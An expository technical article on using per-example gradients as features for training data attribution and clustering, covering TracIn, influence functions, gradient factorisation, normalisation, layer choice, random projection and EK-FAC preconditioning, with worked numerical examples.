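# Per-example gradients as features: what gradient similarity reveals about training data

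## What a per-example gradient is and how attribution uses it

A per-example gradient is a list of numbers, one for each adjustable weight in a machine-learning model. Each number is the rate at which the model's error on a single example would change as that weight changes. Training works by computing such gradients and moving the weights in the opposite direction. Researchers also use them for training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to something the model does. More recently, they have begun to treat the gradient as a description of the example itself and to group examples by gradient, hoping to find sets that teach the same skill. Researchers disagree about what the examples in such groups have in common. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) takes similar gradients as a sign that examples call for similar computation. In *Form Over Content In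 Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that similarity among question-answering examples mostly reflects the format of the answer.

### Loss, weights and gradients

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A small network that recognizes handwritten digits may have a few hundred thousand of them, and a large language model may have billions. The loss measures how wrong the model is on one example. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over tokens. When an example consists of a prompt and a desired answer, Kim and colleagues average over the answer tokens only, as instruction tuning usually does.

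Write ℓ(w, z) for the loss on example z of a model with weights w. The gradient g(z) is the vector of partial derivatives of that loss. Its entry for a given weight is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises and the others stay put. The whole vector points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent, the standard training procedure, steps the other way:

w_new = w − η g(z)

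Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

Ordinary training does not keep the gradient of each example. The model processes a minibatch, a handful of examples, and takes one step along their average gradient. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, pointed out that most software of the time could not separate the examples within a batch. Collecting individual gradients as data therefore takes extra work, and each gradient has as many entries as the model has weights. Training usually does leave behind checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at particular moments. Because the gradient depends on the weights, an example has a different gradient at every checkpoint.

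Two common ways to compare gradients are the dot product and the cosine. The dot product a·b multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, so it runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on direction. If one gradient doubles in length, the dot product doubles but the cosine doesn't change.

### How a step on one example changes the loss on another

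Suppose the model takes one step on a training example z, and the question is what happens to its loss on some other example z'. The weights move by −η g(z). For a small move, the loss on z' changes by about the dot product of its own gradient with that move:

ℓ(w − η g(z), z') − ℓ(w, z') ≈ −η g(z)·g(z')

This first-order approximation treats the loss as linear near w and drops a remainder that shrinks with the square of η. The step on z lowers the loss on z' when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, which makes their dot product positive, and raises it when they point in opposing directions.

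A model with two weights is enough to check the formula. Its prediction is w·x and its loss is ½(w·x − y)², where x is the input and y the target. The gradient is then (w·x − y)x, the error times the input. Suppose the weights start at w = (0,0) and the training example is x = (1,0), y = 1. The model predicts 0, so the error is −1 and the gradient is (−1,0). For a test example x' = (1,1), y' = 1, the gradient is (−1,−1). The dot product of the two gradients is 1, so with a learning rate of η = 0.1 the formula predicts that a step on the training example will change the test loss by −0.100. The step moves the weights to (0.1,0) and the test prediction to 0.1, which lowers the test loss from 0.500 to 0.405, a change of −0.095. The difference of 0.005 comes from the curvature of the loss, which the formula doesn't include.

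If the test example's target is −1 instead and everything else stays the same, its gradient flips to (1,1), the dot product becomes −1, and the formula predicts that its loss will rise by 0.100. The true rise is 0.105. Training on one example now raises the loss on the other, even though their inputs are as similar as before.

The dot product is symmetric, so the approximation also works in reverse, and a step on z' would change the loss on z by about the same amount. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses this reverse direction. It trains a model briefly towards a generated text and briefly away from it, then ranks the training examples by how much their losses changed.

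### TracIn: adding up the steps

Training takes many steps, and attribution has to combine them. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts with an idealized method that measures how far the loss on z' falls each time training uses z, and credits that fall to z. If training uses one example at a time, the credits of all the training examples add up exactly to the total fall in the loss on z' over the run.

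Nobody can keep these books for a test example chosen after training has finished. Pruthi and colleagues therefore replace each recorded fall with the first-order estimate, and the full run with a few checkpoints. The result is TracIn (they call the checkpoint version TracInCP):

TracIn(z, z') = Σᵢ ηᵢ gᵢ(z)·gᵢ(z')

The sum runs over checkpoints, gᵢ is the gradient at checkpoint i, and ηᵢ is the learning rate during the training leading up to it. The minus sign is gone because the score counts a decrease in loss as positive. Training examples with positive scores are proponents of the prediction on z', and those with negative scores are opponents.

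An opponent is often a training example that resembles the test example but has a different label. One of the models that Pruthi and colleagues examined sorts Wikipedia abstracts into 14 classes. For the abstract on Manuel Azaña, a president of the Spanish Republic whose correct class is "office holder", the top opponents included a Polish Renaissance poet and a boy-band singer, both of whom were also politicians but were labelled "artist". Training on each of these examples had pushed the model towards classifying a politician's biography as an artist's.

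The two-weight model shows why the choice of checkpoints matters. A second step on the same training example starts from (0.1,0), where the dot product is 0.81, so the score after two steps is 0.100 + 0.081 = 0.181, while the test loss actually fell by 0.172. With more steps, the weights approach (1,0), where the model fits both examples and both gradients are zero. By then, training on this one example has reduced the test loss from 0.5 to zero, but a score from the final checkpoint alone would also be zero. Pruthi and colleagues recommend taking checkpoints from stretches where the loss is falling steadily. On a digit-reading network with 240,000 weights, they found that one checkpoint from the middle of training tracked the step-by-step score better than the last one did. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy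 even when they are chosen well.

On the same small network, Pruthi and colleagues tested the single-step estimate by comparing the predicted change at each step with the actual change for 100 test images, and found a correlation of 0.978. This strongly supports the approximation for small steps on a small model, though it can fail in other conditions.

The best-known TracIn experiment changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ranked the training examples by self-influence, the TracIn score of an example with itself. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions and for one other method. Because the dot product of a vector with itself is its squared length, this result shows that mislabelled examples have long gradients. That is useful for cleaning data, but it doesn't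 show whether the dot products between different examples are right.

### Influence functions: changing the training set

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start from a counterfactual. What would the loss on z' be if the training set had never contained z and the model had been fitted again without it? Retraining once for each example would settle the matter, but *Concept Influence* (2026) describes leave-one-out retraining as prohibitively expensive even for small models. An influence function, a tool from robust statistics, estimates the answer from the model already in hand. Give z a little extra weight ε in the training loss, let the model settle at its new best fit, and take the derivative of the loss on z' with respect to ε:

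I(z, z') = −g(z')·H⁻¹g(z)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Removing z from a set of n examples means setting ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in the loss on z' is −I/n. The sign convention is the opposite of TracIn's, so a helpful example has a negative I.

The inverse Hessian accounts for the fact that a refitted model has to fit all the other examples too. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. Along a direction of high curvature, even a small move greatly increases the loss on the rest of the data, so the best fit barely shifts. Along a flat direction, it can shift a long way. Including the inverse Hessian can therefore change whether a training example counts as helpful or harmful. Suppose two weights have curvatures 100 and 1,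 and the gradients are (3,1) and (3,−1). The plain dot product is 9 − 1 = 8, which makes z a proponent. With the inverse Hessian, the first term shrinks to 0.09 and the total is −0.91, so I is +0.91 and z is harmful. Koh and Liang saw the same kind of reversal in a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, though many of them hurt.

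They also checked the formula against real retraining. For a linear classifier of the ten digits, they removed each of the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence in turn, and the actual changes in loss closely matched the predictions. The theory was made for this setting, since its derivation assumes that the weights sit at the minimum of a strictly convex loss, a bowl with a single lowest point.

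Neural networks break this assumption, and so does the two-weight model if (1,0) is its only training input. Any weights of the form (1,a) then fit perfectly, so the curvature along the second weight is zero, H has no inverse, and there is no unique refitted model. The usual repair replaces H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related matrix that cannot have negative curvature, and adds a small constant λ to its diagonal. This also changes what the formula estimates. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) derives the repaired formula as the exact solution of a different, linearised problem. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes that problem as raising or lowering the loss on z while penalising movement away from the current weights and outputs, which is quite different from removing an example and retraining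 from scratch. H is also too large to compute for large models, so practical methods estimate it.

TracIn estimates how much the loss on z' fell at the steps that used z in the actual training run. The influence function estimates how the fitted model would differ if z counted for more or less. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) similarly distinguishes TracIn, which holds the training set fixed and follows the weights through time, from the earlier methods, which vary the training set. If a document appears twice, deleting one copy may change nothing, so an influence function should give each copy a score near zero, whereas TracIn assigns influence to both. Pruthi and colleagues consider this a weakness of measuring influence by removal, because the two copies together did matter, but near zero is the right answer for someone deciding whether to delete a single document.

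### From a score to a feature vector

Both formulas are dot products between a vector that depends only on z and a vector that depends only on z'. For TracIn with one checkpoint, these vectors are the gradients themselves, up to a constant. With several checkpoints, each vector is the example's gradients from all the checkpoints concatenated, with each gradient multiplied by √ηᵢ. When H is positive definite (the loss curves upwards in every direction), the influence function is, apart from its sign, the dot product of H^(−1/2)g(z) and H^(−1/2)g(z'), so the curvature rescales each gradient separately before the two are compared.

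Each training example therefore has its own vector, which doesn't depend on the choice of z'. In machine learning such a vector is called a feature vector, and there are standard tools for working with large collections of them. Pruthi and colleagues propose loading the gradients into a nearest-neighbour library to search for the influential examples for any test case. Liu and Pruthi (2021), in *TracIn*, scaled each gradient to length 1, used one minus the similarity as a distance, and clustered a set of zucchini photographs into finer groups. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) represents whole documents by their gradients and ranks them by alignment with a target set.

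Rosser's *Gradient Atoms* doesn't need a query. Standard attribution needs a behaviour to trace, and checking Q behaviours against N documents takes Q × N comparisons, none of which help if the user didn't think of the behaviour that matters. *Gradient Atoms* instead breaks all the documents' gradients into a shared set of directions, with a few accounting for each document, and then looks at what the documents behind each direction have in common.

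A TracIn score is an estimated change in a particular loss. Scaling the gradients to length 1 loses part of that meaning, since a cosine keeps the sign of the predicted change but discards its size. There can be good reason to do so. LESS, a method that selects fine-tuning data by gradient similarity, uses the cosine so that long answers do not dominate the ranking because of the lengths of their gradients, as Kim and colleagues explain. Clustering loses more of the meaning, because no formula defines what the members of a cluster share. A person has to read them and decide, and there may be more than one candidate. A cluster of arithmetic problems with one-number answers, for example, shares at least a subject and an answer format.

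### Older forms of the idea

Gradients were used as features before deep learning. In 1998 Jaakkola and Haussler, in *Exploiting generative models in discriminative classifiers*, described each example by the gradient of its log-likelihood under a probability model. They compared examples using a dot product weighted by the inverse of the Fisher information, a curvature matrix. This is called the Fisher kernel, where a kernel is a function that measures how similar two examples are. They named clustering as one possible use. In one experiment they deliberately chose the worst model they could, one that assigns every DNA fragment the same probability. A classifier using its gradients still beat two better probability models used on their own. The model had learned nothing about DNA, but its gradients were informative because they recorded which letter stood at which position. This was an early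 sign that gradients can separate examples by surface features even when the model has learned nothing about the data.

The neural tangent kernel, introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018), takes dot products between gradients of a network's outputs, whereas attribution uses gradients of the loss. The kernel determines how a training step on one input changes the output on another. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) adds up the same dot products along the whole path of training, much as TracIn does at its checkpoints. *Neural Tangent Kernel* proves that the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. In a real network it changes as the weights do, so two examples with similar gradients at one checkpoint may have quite different ones at the next.

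## What makes two gradients similar: inputs, errors and length

Most of the weights in a language model belong to linear layers, which multiply a vector by a matrix. The gradient of such a layer is computed from the layer's input and the model's error, so the similarity between two texts' gradients depends on both.

### The gradient of a linear layer

A linear layer takes an input vector a, its activation, and computes the output s = Wa, where W is the matrix of weights. Let δ be the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to s. A positive entry in δ means that the corresponding output is too high, and a negative entry means that it is too low. Training software computes δ by working backwards from the end of the network, so its usual name is the backpropagated error. The weight Wᵢⱼ multiplies the input aⱼ and adds the result to the output sᵢ, which means that the loss changes with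 this weight at the rate δᵢaⱼ. Arranged as a matrix, these rates form an outer product:

∇ℓ = δaᵀ

For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, all 16 million entries of the gradient follow from 8,000 numbers.

The dot product of two such gradients separates into two factors:

Σᵢⱼ (δᵢaⱼ)(δ'ᵢa'ⱼ) = (δ·δ')(a·a')

Comparing a gradient with itself in this way gives its squared length, so its length is |δ||a|. Goodfellow used this fact to find the length of every example's gradient without building the gradients themselves. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives the cosine:

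cos(g, g') = cos(a, a') × cos(δ, δ')

*ResRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the dot-product version for a language model's output layer. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to each layer and adds up the results.

The activation is the model's representation of the context at that point. The error describes what the model got wrong, in terms of how the layer's outputs need to change. If the cosine between two activations or between two errors is near zero, the gradients are nearly unrelated, even if the other cosine is high.

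### Same topic, different answer

The output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, which the model converts into a probability. With the cross-entropy loss, this layer's error δ is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct token.

Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions with a letter and gives A, B, C and D a probability of 0.25 each. If A is correct, the error is (−0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). If B is correct, it is (0.25, −0.75, 0.25, 0.25). The dot product of these vectors is −0.25 and each has a squared length of 0.75, so their cosine is −1/3.

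If two questions on the same topic have an activation cosine of 0.9, but the answer to one is A and the answer to the other is B, their gradients have a cosine of 0.9 × (−1/3) = −0.30. Two questions on unrelated topics, with an activation cosine of 0.3 and the same answer A, have a gradient cosine of 0.3 × 1 = +0.30. Clustering by these gradients would put the unrelated questions together and separate the related ones. Shuffling the answer options would change the clusters, even though the topics would stay the same.

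The error also depends on what the model would have written instead. Suppose the model gives 0.9 of its probability to the word "The", as the start of a sentence, and 0.025 to each letter. The errors for the correct answers A and B now have a cosine of +0.43, because both include the 0.9 wrongly given to "The". A shared answer format can therefore make gradients similar even when the answers differ.

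This example covers only the output layer. In a hidden layer, δ has been backpropagated through all the later layers, so it also depends on how they use that layer's output. Kim and colleagues excluded the output layer from their controlled comparison of answer formats, so this example can't explain their result by itself.

### From one prediction to a whole text

A text has an activation and an error at each token position, and the gradient of a layer adds up their outer products. For two texts, the dot product is therefore a double sum:

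g·g' = Σₜ Σᵤ (δₜ·δ'ᵤ)(aₜ·a'ᵤ)

Every token of one text meets every token of the other, and a pair contributes a lot when both its activations and its errors match. (With a loss averaged over tokens, the sum is also divided by the two token counts.)

The double sum is also a practical way to compute the dot product. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) extended the calculation of gradient lengths to token sequences, for training that protects privacy by limiting the effect of any single example. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) did the same for dot products between examples. It builds one table comparing the activations at all pairs of positions and another comparing the errors, then multiplies the tables entry by entry and sums the results. For two texts of T tokens each, this takes less memory than building the gradients when 2T² is less than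 the number of weights in the layer. For the 4,000-by-4,000 layer, the limit is about 2,800 tokens per text. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) points out that the advantage depends on the length of the texts and the number of target examples.

When the loss covers only the answer, the output layer has errors only at the positions that predict answer tokens. In lower layers, prompt positions can have errors too, because attention, which passes information from earlier positions to later ones in a transformer, also passes errors back the other way during training. The prompt can therefore shape the gradient both through the activations at the answer positions and through the errors at its own positions.

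Frequent tokens gain weight because the number of pairs grows with the product of their counts in the two texts. Suppose two texts share one distinctive word, which contributes 1.0 to the dot product, and each also contains ten commas. If every pair of commas contributes 0.02, the 100 pairs together contribute 2.0, twice as much as the distinctive word. Taking the cosine doesn't help, because it divides both contributions by the same number. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) limited the problem by keeping only the ten positions with the largest gradients in each text, so that unimportant words could not dominate the dot product through repetition.

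### Long answers

How an answer's length affects the size of its gradient depends on whether the loss sums or averages over tokens. Suppose each token's gradient has a part shared by all tokens in this kind of text and a part that varies at random. Summing over T tokens multiplies the shared part by T but the random part only by about √T, so long answers have larger gradients. As T grows, averaging leaves the shared part the same size but shrinks the random part, so short answers tend to have larger gradients.

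Cosine removes these differences in size, but long answers still have less noise in their gradient's direction. If the shared part of the gradient has norm 1 and the random part of a single token's gradient has norm 10, two texts of 10 tokens have an expected cosine of about 0.09, and two texts of 1,000 tokens have one of about 0.91, although the shared part is the same in all four. A higher cosine between long texts may therefore mean only that more of the noise has averaged out. Real tokens are not independent, so actual values will differ. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which influence still tracked answer length in LESS, a data-selection method that uses cosine.

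### Large losses and outliers

Because the error is a factor in the gradient, examples with large errors tend to have long gradients. Yeh and colleagues show that TracIn and influence functions both have the form L(x) S(x,x') L(x'), where S measures how similarly the model treats the two inputs and each L measures how strongly the loss responds to the model's output. *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018) argues that most of the variation in gradient length between examples comes from the error at the final layer, and uses that error as an upper bound on gradient length that takes little compute.

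A mislabelled or unusual training example can therefore rank high for many unrelated test cases. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured how often this happens with influence functions. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and retrieved the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. Up to 50,000 different images could have appeared in these lists, but only 4,869 did, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.511.

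The remedy, RelatIF, is to find the training example that would change the loss on a test case most if every example could move the model by the same amount. One version divides the influence by the length of the change in the weights, |H⁻¹g(z)|. For a given test case, this ranks the training examples by the cosine between H⁻¹g(z) and the test gradient. With RelatIF, the lists contained 26,430 different images on average, with a mean probability of 0.928.

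The outliers did affect the model, however. When Barshan and colleagues removed the top example for each of 100 test digits and retrained a simple classifier, the examples chosen by influence functions changed the model about ten times as much as those chosen by RelatIF. Someone looking for bad training data may want those high-influence examples. RelatIF is better suited to finding typical examples that resemble the test case, which is also what clustering usually needs.

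Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, studied the opposite case, where the loss is small. They trained a classifier to distinguish frogs from airplanes using 10,000 photographs and 150 handwritten zeros labelled as airplanes. The classifier labelled every test zero an airplane, whereas its predictions on them were close to chance when the 150 zeros were left out of training, so those zeros were clearly responsible. But the network had learned them so easily that their losses were generally several orders of magnitude below those of the photographs. None of the four influence methods tested, including TracIn, consistently ranked the training zeros among the five most influential examples.

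Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. Scaling each gradient to length 1 removed it, and the top five were then consistently handwritten digits. In a separate test on ordinary photographs, they deleted the training examples that each method ranked highest and retrained. Deletions based on unit-length gradients changed the prediction at least as much as those based on the original rankings, whatever fraction of the data they deleted. This result favours cosine more strongly than RelatIF's retraining test does. One possible reason is that Hammoudeh and Lowd removed whole groups. Once the model has learned what 150 similar examples have in common, each example's gradient is small, even though the group matters a great deal.

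Scaling gradients to unit length does not remove directions that nearly all the examples share. In *DeGMatch*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) examined gradients of long worked solutions to mathematics problems in five candidate pools. After they subtracted the average gradient, 50 directions accounted for 86.7–89.4% of the remaining variance. A test that used a ranking to identify which of five targets the method was supposed to match was right 56% of the time when the ranking used only those 50 directions, and 71% of the time when the average and those directions were removed. Two gradients can therefore have a high cosine because both examples are long mathematical solutions, whatever the problems require.

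### What remains after an example has been learned

If training raises the probability of the correct answer A in the earlier four-option question from 0.25 to 0.97, leaving 0.01 for each of the others, the error shrinks from (−0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) to (−0.03, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). It points in the same direction but is 25 times shorter. If the activation stays the same, the gradient of the output layer shrinks by the same factor. The dot product between the gradients of two questions that have both improved this much falls by a factor of 625, while their cosine does not change.

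If the model gave the correct answer a probability of exactly 1, the gradient would be zero and its cosine with any other gradient would be undefined. When the probability is just below 1, the gradient's direction depends on how the small remainder is spread over the wrong answers. That spread may have little to do with what the model learned from the example, yet scaling the gradient to length 1 gives it as much weight as a large error elsewhere. Cosine therefore lets easily learned examples, such as the handwritten zeros, count again, but their directions may be mostly noise.

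Unlike gradients, activations don't vanish when the model predicts a token well, because the model still has to represent the token's context. Activations show what the model represents now, while gradients show what training on an example would still change. Gradients also depend on the word that comes next in the training text. In a sentence that begins "The capital of France is", the activation just before the next word is the same whether the text continues with "Paris" or "Lyon", so comparing activations at that position would not distinguish the two continuations. Their gradients can be very different. If the model gives Paris a probability of 0.97 and Lyon and two other cities 0.01 each, the output-layer gradient for "Lyon" is 40 times as long as the one for "Paris", and the two have a cosine of −0.81.

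Activations are easier to get than gradients because they need no backward pass. Lin and colleagues use them as a stand-in for gradients in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own correct and incorrect answers. Penalizing a wrong answer can also make a right one less likely if the two share many reasoning steps. Their method therefore reduces the penalty on tokens in wrong answers whose internal representations resemble those of tokens in correct answers. They leave out the error factor, so their bound limits how strongly two updates can interact but doesn't determine whether one helps or hurts the other.

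The extra information in gradients doesn't clearly make them better for choosing data. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 10,000 mathematical solutions selected in different ways. The average score across eight benchmarks was 55.0 with random selection, 57.0 with LESS, which compares gradients, and 58.2 with RDS+, which compares representations. Picking the longest solutions gave 58.7. Lee and colleagues' own method, which uses gradients after removing the shared directions, reached 60.7, but it first narrows the pool by comparing the text of the problems, so the gain doesn't come from gradients alone.

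### Which layers to compare

The dot product of two gradients over a whole network is the sum of their dot products in each layer. The overall cosine is a weighted sum of each layer's cosine, and layers with long gradients get the most weight. These weights can be very uneven. In an image classifier that Hammoudeh and Lowd examined, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient length of the images under attack. They therefore tried scaling each layer separately, which gave the best results in their deletion test on ordinary photographs, except when they removed a large share of the data.

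Many earlier studies used only the last layer's gradient to save computation. Yeh and colleagues argued that this was a poor choice. In a small network that sorted news articles by topic, the average gradient cosine between two test examples rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.075, 0.21 and then 0.23 in the last. They attributed the rise to "shared logic", meaning that later layers process different inputs in increasingly similar ways, so their gradients are less specific to the example.

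Yeh and colleagues also described a cancellation effect. If many examples push the same weight in conflicting directions, each receives a large influence score even though the weight barely moves. They measured this by dividing the total size of the individual pushes by the distance the weights moved. The effect was clearest in the biases, constants that a layer adds to its outputs. The news classifier had 102 biases among its 21,222 parameters outside the word embeddings. Their gradients added up to more than those of all the other weights (627,206 against 559,142), but the biases moved only 0.74 during training while the other weights moved 4.37. Biases are so uninformative partly because, in the factorisation, a bias acts like a weight whose input is always 1, so its gradient is just δ and includes no direct comparison of the contexts.

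Yeh and colleagues recommended using the other end of the network, the word embedding layer, which is a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The input to this layer only identifies the token, so a·a' is 1 for two occurrences of the same token and 0 otherwise. As *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (2025) notes, a token's gradient is zero outside that token's row of the table. The similarity between two texts in this layer therefore comes only from tokens they share.

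The similarity depends on how each word was used as well as on which words the texts share, because the errors have come back through the whole network and carry information about usage. Yeh and colleagues compared sentence pairs that all contained the word "not", in a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The gradient dot product for "not" was 0.34 when both pairs used it as a negation and had the same label. It was −0.12 when the labels differed, and −0.05 when one pair used it in the phrase "not only". Texts with no ordinary words in common can still have similar gradients because they share the markers that open and close every input.

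To test the scores, they deleted the top-ranked training examples for a test case, retrained the model and measured how far its score for the correct class fell. They also tried replacing the activation comparison with a standard measure of word overlap. The table gives the average change on three tasks for BERT, an early transformer. A larger drop means the method found examples that mattered more.

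| Task | Last layer | Word overlap with errors | Word embeddings, top ten positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | −0.013 | −0.067 | −0.099 |
| News topics | −0.021 | −0.090 | −0.174 |
| Sentence inference | 0.006 | −0.004 | −0.198 |

Word overlap achieves more than half of the effect for toxic comments and news topics, so much of the success on those tasks may come from shared vocabulary. But it achieves almost none of the effect for sentence inference, where a single negation can reverse the label. Yeh and colleagues limit their finding about the last layer to models trained to give one classification score, and warn that it may not hold for models that generate text.

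In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) repeated the comparison with four language models of up to seven billion parameters. They corrupted part of the training data for eight language-understanding tasks, removed the 30% of examples with the lowest influence scores and retrained. The amount of cancellation in a layer had little or no correlation with the accuracy of the retrained model. Early and middle attention layers usually worked best, and the final classification layer was again weak when the scores were averaged.

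Much of that weakness came from averaging the scores, because a few very large scores can outweigh all the others. When the scores were instead combined by voting, with each validation example's votes going to the training examples that were least helpful for it, TracIn on the final layer of Mistral 7B rose from 12th place to joint first. The choice of layer also matters less if the scores don't work at all. With averaged scores on Llama-3.2 1B, no layer or method beat removing examples at random. Yeh and colleagues looked for the examples behind individual predictions, while Vitel and Chhabra looked for bad data affecting a whole task. Neither study shows that one layer is best for grouping examples by what a model learns from them.

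## Turning raw gradients into comparable features

Before comparing two gradients, a researcher has to choose a loss, a set of weights and a checkpoint, and decide whether to compress the gradients, rescale them or remove what they all have in common. Each choice can change which examples come out as similar, so two studies that both report gradient similarity may have measured quite different things. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that offers many of these choices as settings.

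### Loss, weights and checkpoint

For prompts with answers, the usual choice is the average loss over the answer tokens. Some behaviours have no reference answer, so Quirke and colleagues generate several answers to one prompt, have another language model score how strongly each shows the behaviour, and use a reinforcement-learning loss that favours answers with above-average scores. The gradient then depends on that model's scores as well as on the text.

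A loss doesn't need labels either. In *No Train, all Gain*, Simoncini, Gidaris and colleagues (2024) computed gradients of self-supervised losses on image models without changing the models' weights. One of these losses is low when patches of the same image have similar representations and patches of different images don't. They took the gradient for a single layer near the end of the network and compressed it to the size of the model's embedding, the vector that normally represents the image. They scaled the compressed gradient and the embedding each to length 1, joined them and reduced the result to the embedding's original size. They tested these features, which they call FUNGI, by classifying each image using the labels of its nearest neighbours.

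Across 11 datasets, adding gradients from three losses raised average accuracy from 59.2% to 63.6% for one model and from 79.9% to 81.7% for a stronger one. This was early evidence that projected gradients add information to embeddings. The choice of loss mattered, since the gradient of one loss alone lowered the first model's accuracy to 58.9%. Part of the gain may come from extra image processing, because the patch loss processes 49 overlapping patches, while the ordinary embedding comes from one pass over the whole image.

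The next choice is which weights to include in the gradient. Leaving out a layer removes its term from the dot product. LoRA instead freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes (W + BA)a. The gradient then covers only A and B. According to *LESS* (2024), the LoRA gradient of Llama-2-7B has less than 2% as many entries as the model has weights.

The gradients of the two LoRA matrices are

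∇B = δ(Aa)ᵀ and ∇A = (Bᵀδ)aᵀ

Training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. At first, A's gradient is zero, and B's gradient is the layer's full gradient with its activations passed through the random matrix A. As training adapts A and B to the data, similarity starts to depend on which parts of the full gradient the learned matrices preserve. LESS trains the adapter on a random 5% of the data before comparing gradients.

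Researchers often cannot choose which checkpoint to use, because developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen usually publish only the final weights. Quirke and colleagues point out that researchers can then apply methods that need intermediate checkpoints only to fine-tuning they run themselves.

### Random projection and CountSketch

At two bytes per number, a full gradient of a seven-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, and 100,000 of them would need 1.4 petabytes. Random projection compresses each gradient to k numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix R, whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability:

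g̃ = Rg/√k

All the gradients must be projected with the same R. Averaged over choices of R, the dot product g̃·g̃' equals g·g'. For any particular R, the typical error is about |g||g'|/√k when the two gradients are nearly orthogonal, and at most √2 times that otherwise. The error in the cosine of two nearly orthogonal gradients is therefore about 1/√k, however many weights the model has. This error is about 0.031 for k = 1,024 and 0.011 for k = 8,192, the size used in LESS. Halving it requires making k four times as large.

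An error of 0.011 hardly matters if the true cosine is 0.5, but it does if the cosine is 0.035, the average that Yeh and colleagues found in the first layer of their news classifier. Searching for the most similar pairs makes the problem worse, because pairs whose errors happen to be positive are more likely to rank highly. A collection of 10,000 examples contains about 50 million pairs. With k = 8,192 and roughly normal errors, the largest error among them would be about 0.06.

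CountSketch has the same average squared error but needs far less computation. It assigns each gradient entry to one of k buckets at random, multiplies it by a random sign and adds up the results in each bucket. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1, −2, 5) and there are two buckets. If the first and third entries go into one bucket with signs + and −, and the second and fourth go into the other with signs − and +, the sketch is (3 + 2, −1 + 5) = (5, 4). Entries that share a bucket add unwanted products to the dot product of two sketches, but the random signs make these products cancel on average.

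For their DeGMatch method, Lee and colleagues used CountSketch to reduce each full gradient of a seven-billion-parameter model to 16,384 numbers. An ordinary random projection to that size would take about 115 trillion operations per gradient, while CountSketch takes about seven billion additions. At four bytes per number, the features for all 93,733 examples in their mathematics pool take up about six gigabytes.

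In a linear layer, the activation and the error can also go through separate random matrices. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DATTRI-LLM*, use the identity

P(δaᵀ)Qᵀ = (Pδ)(Qa)ᵀ

where P and Q are the two projections, so the software never has to build the full gradient. Reducing each side to 64 numbers leaves 64 × 64 = 4,096 per layer, but the error can be larger than for an ordinary projection to 4,096 numbers. If two tokens have nearly parallel activations and unrelated errors, the typical error in the layer's cosine is about 1/√64 = 0.125, compared with 0.016 for the ordinary projection. When the layers have separate random matrices, their errors partly cancel in the total.

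### Preconditioning with EK-FAC

Even an exact cosine can reflect mainly a few directions in which nearly all gradients are large. Preconditioning shrinks those directions using an estimate of the loss curvature. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have 16 million rows and as many columns. EK-FAC, which *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied to models with up to 52 billion parameters, treats each layer separately and replaces this matrix with three smaller estimates:

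1. The average of aaᵀ over many tokens gives a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix that describes how the activations vary. Its eigenvectors are pⱼ.
2. The average of δδᵀ gives a second matrix of the same size for the errors, with eigenvectors qᵢ. These errors come from tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, not from the words that actually follow.
3. Each pair of eigenvectors defines a direction qᵢpⱼᵀ in the layer's weights. A gradient G has the coordinate cᵢⱼ = qᵢᵀGpⱼ along that direction, and the average of cᵢⱼ² over the sampled gradients is the estimated curvature Λᵢⱼ.

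An older method, K-FAC, skips the third estimate and multiplies the eigenvalues of the two matrices, which assumes that the activations and errors vary independently. EK-FAC corrects these products by measuring the average along each direction. For this layer, EK-FAC stores 48 million numbers instead of 256 trillion.

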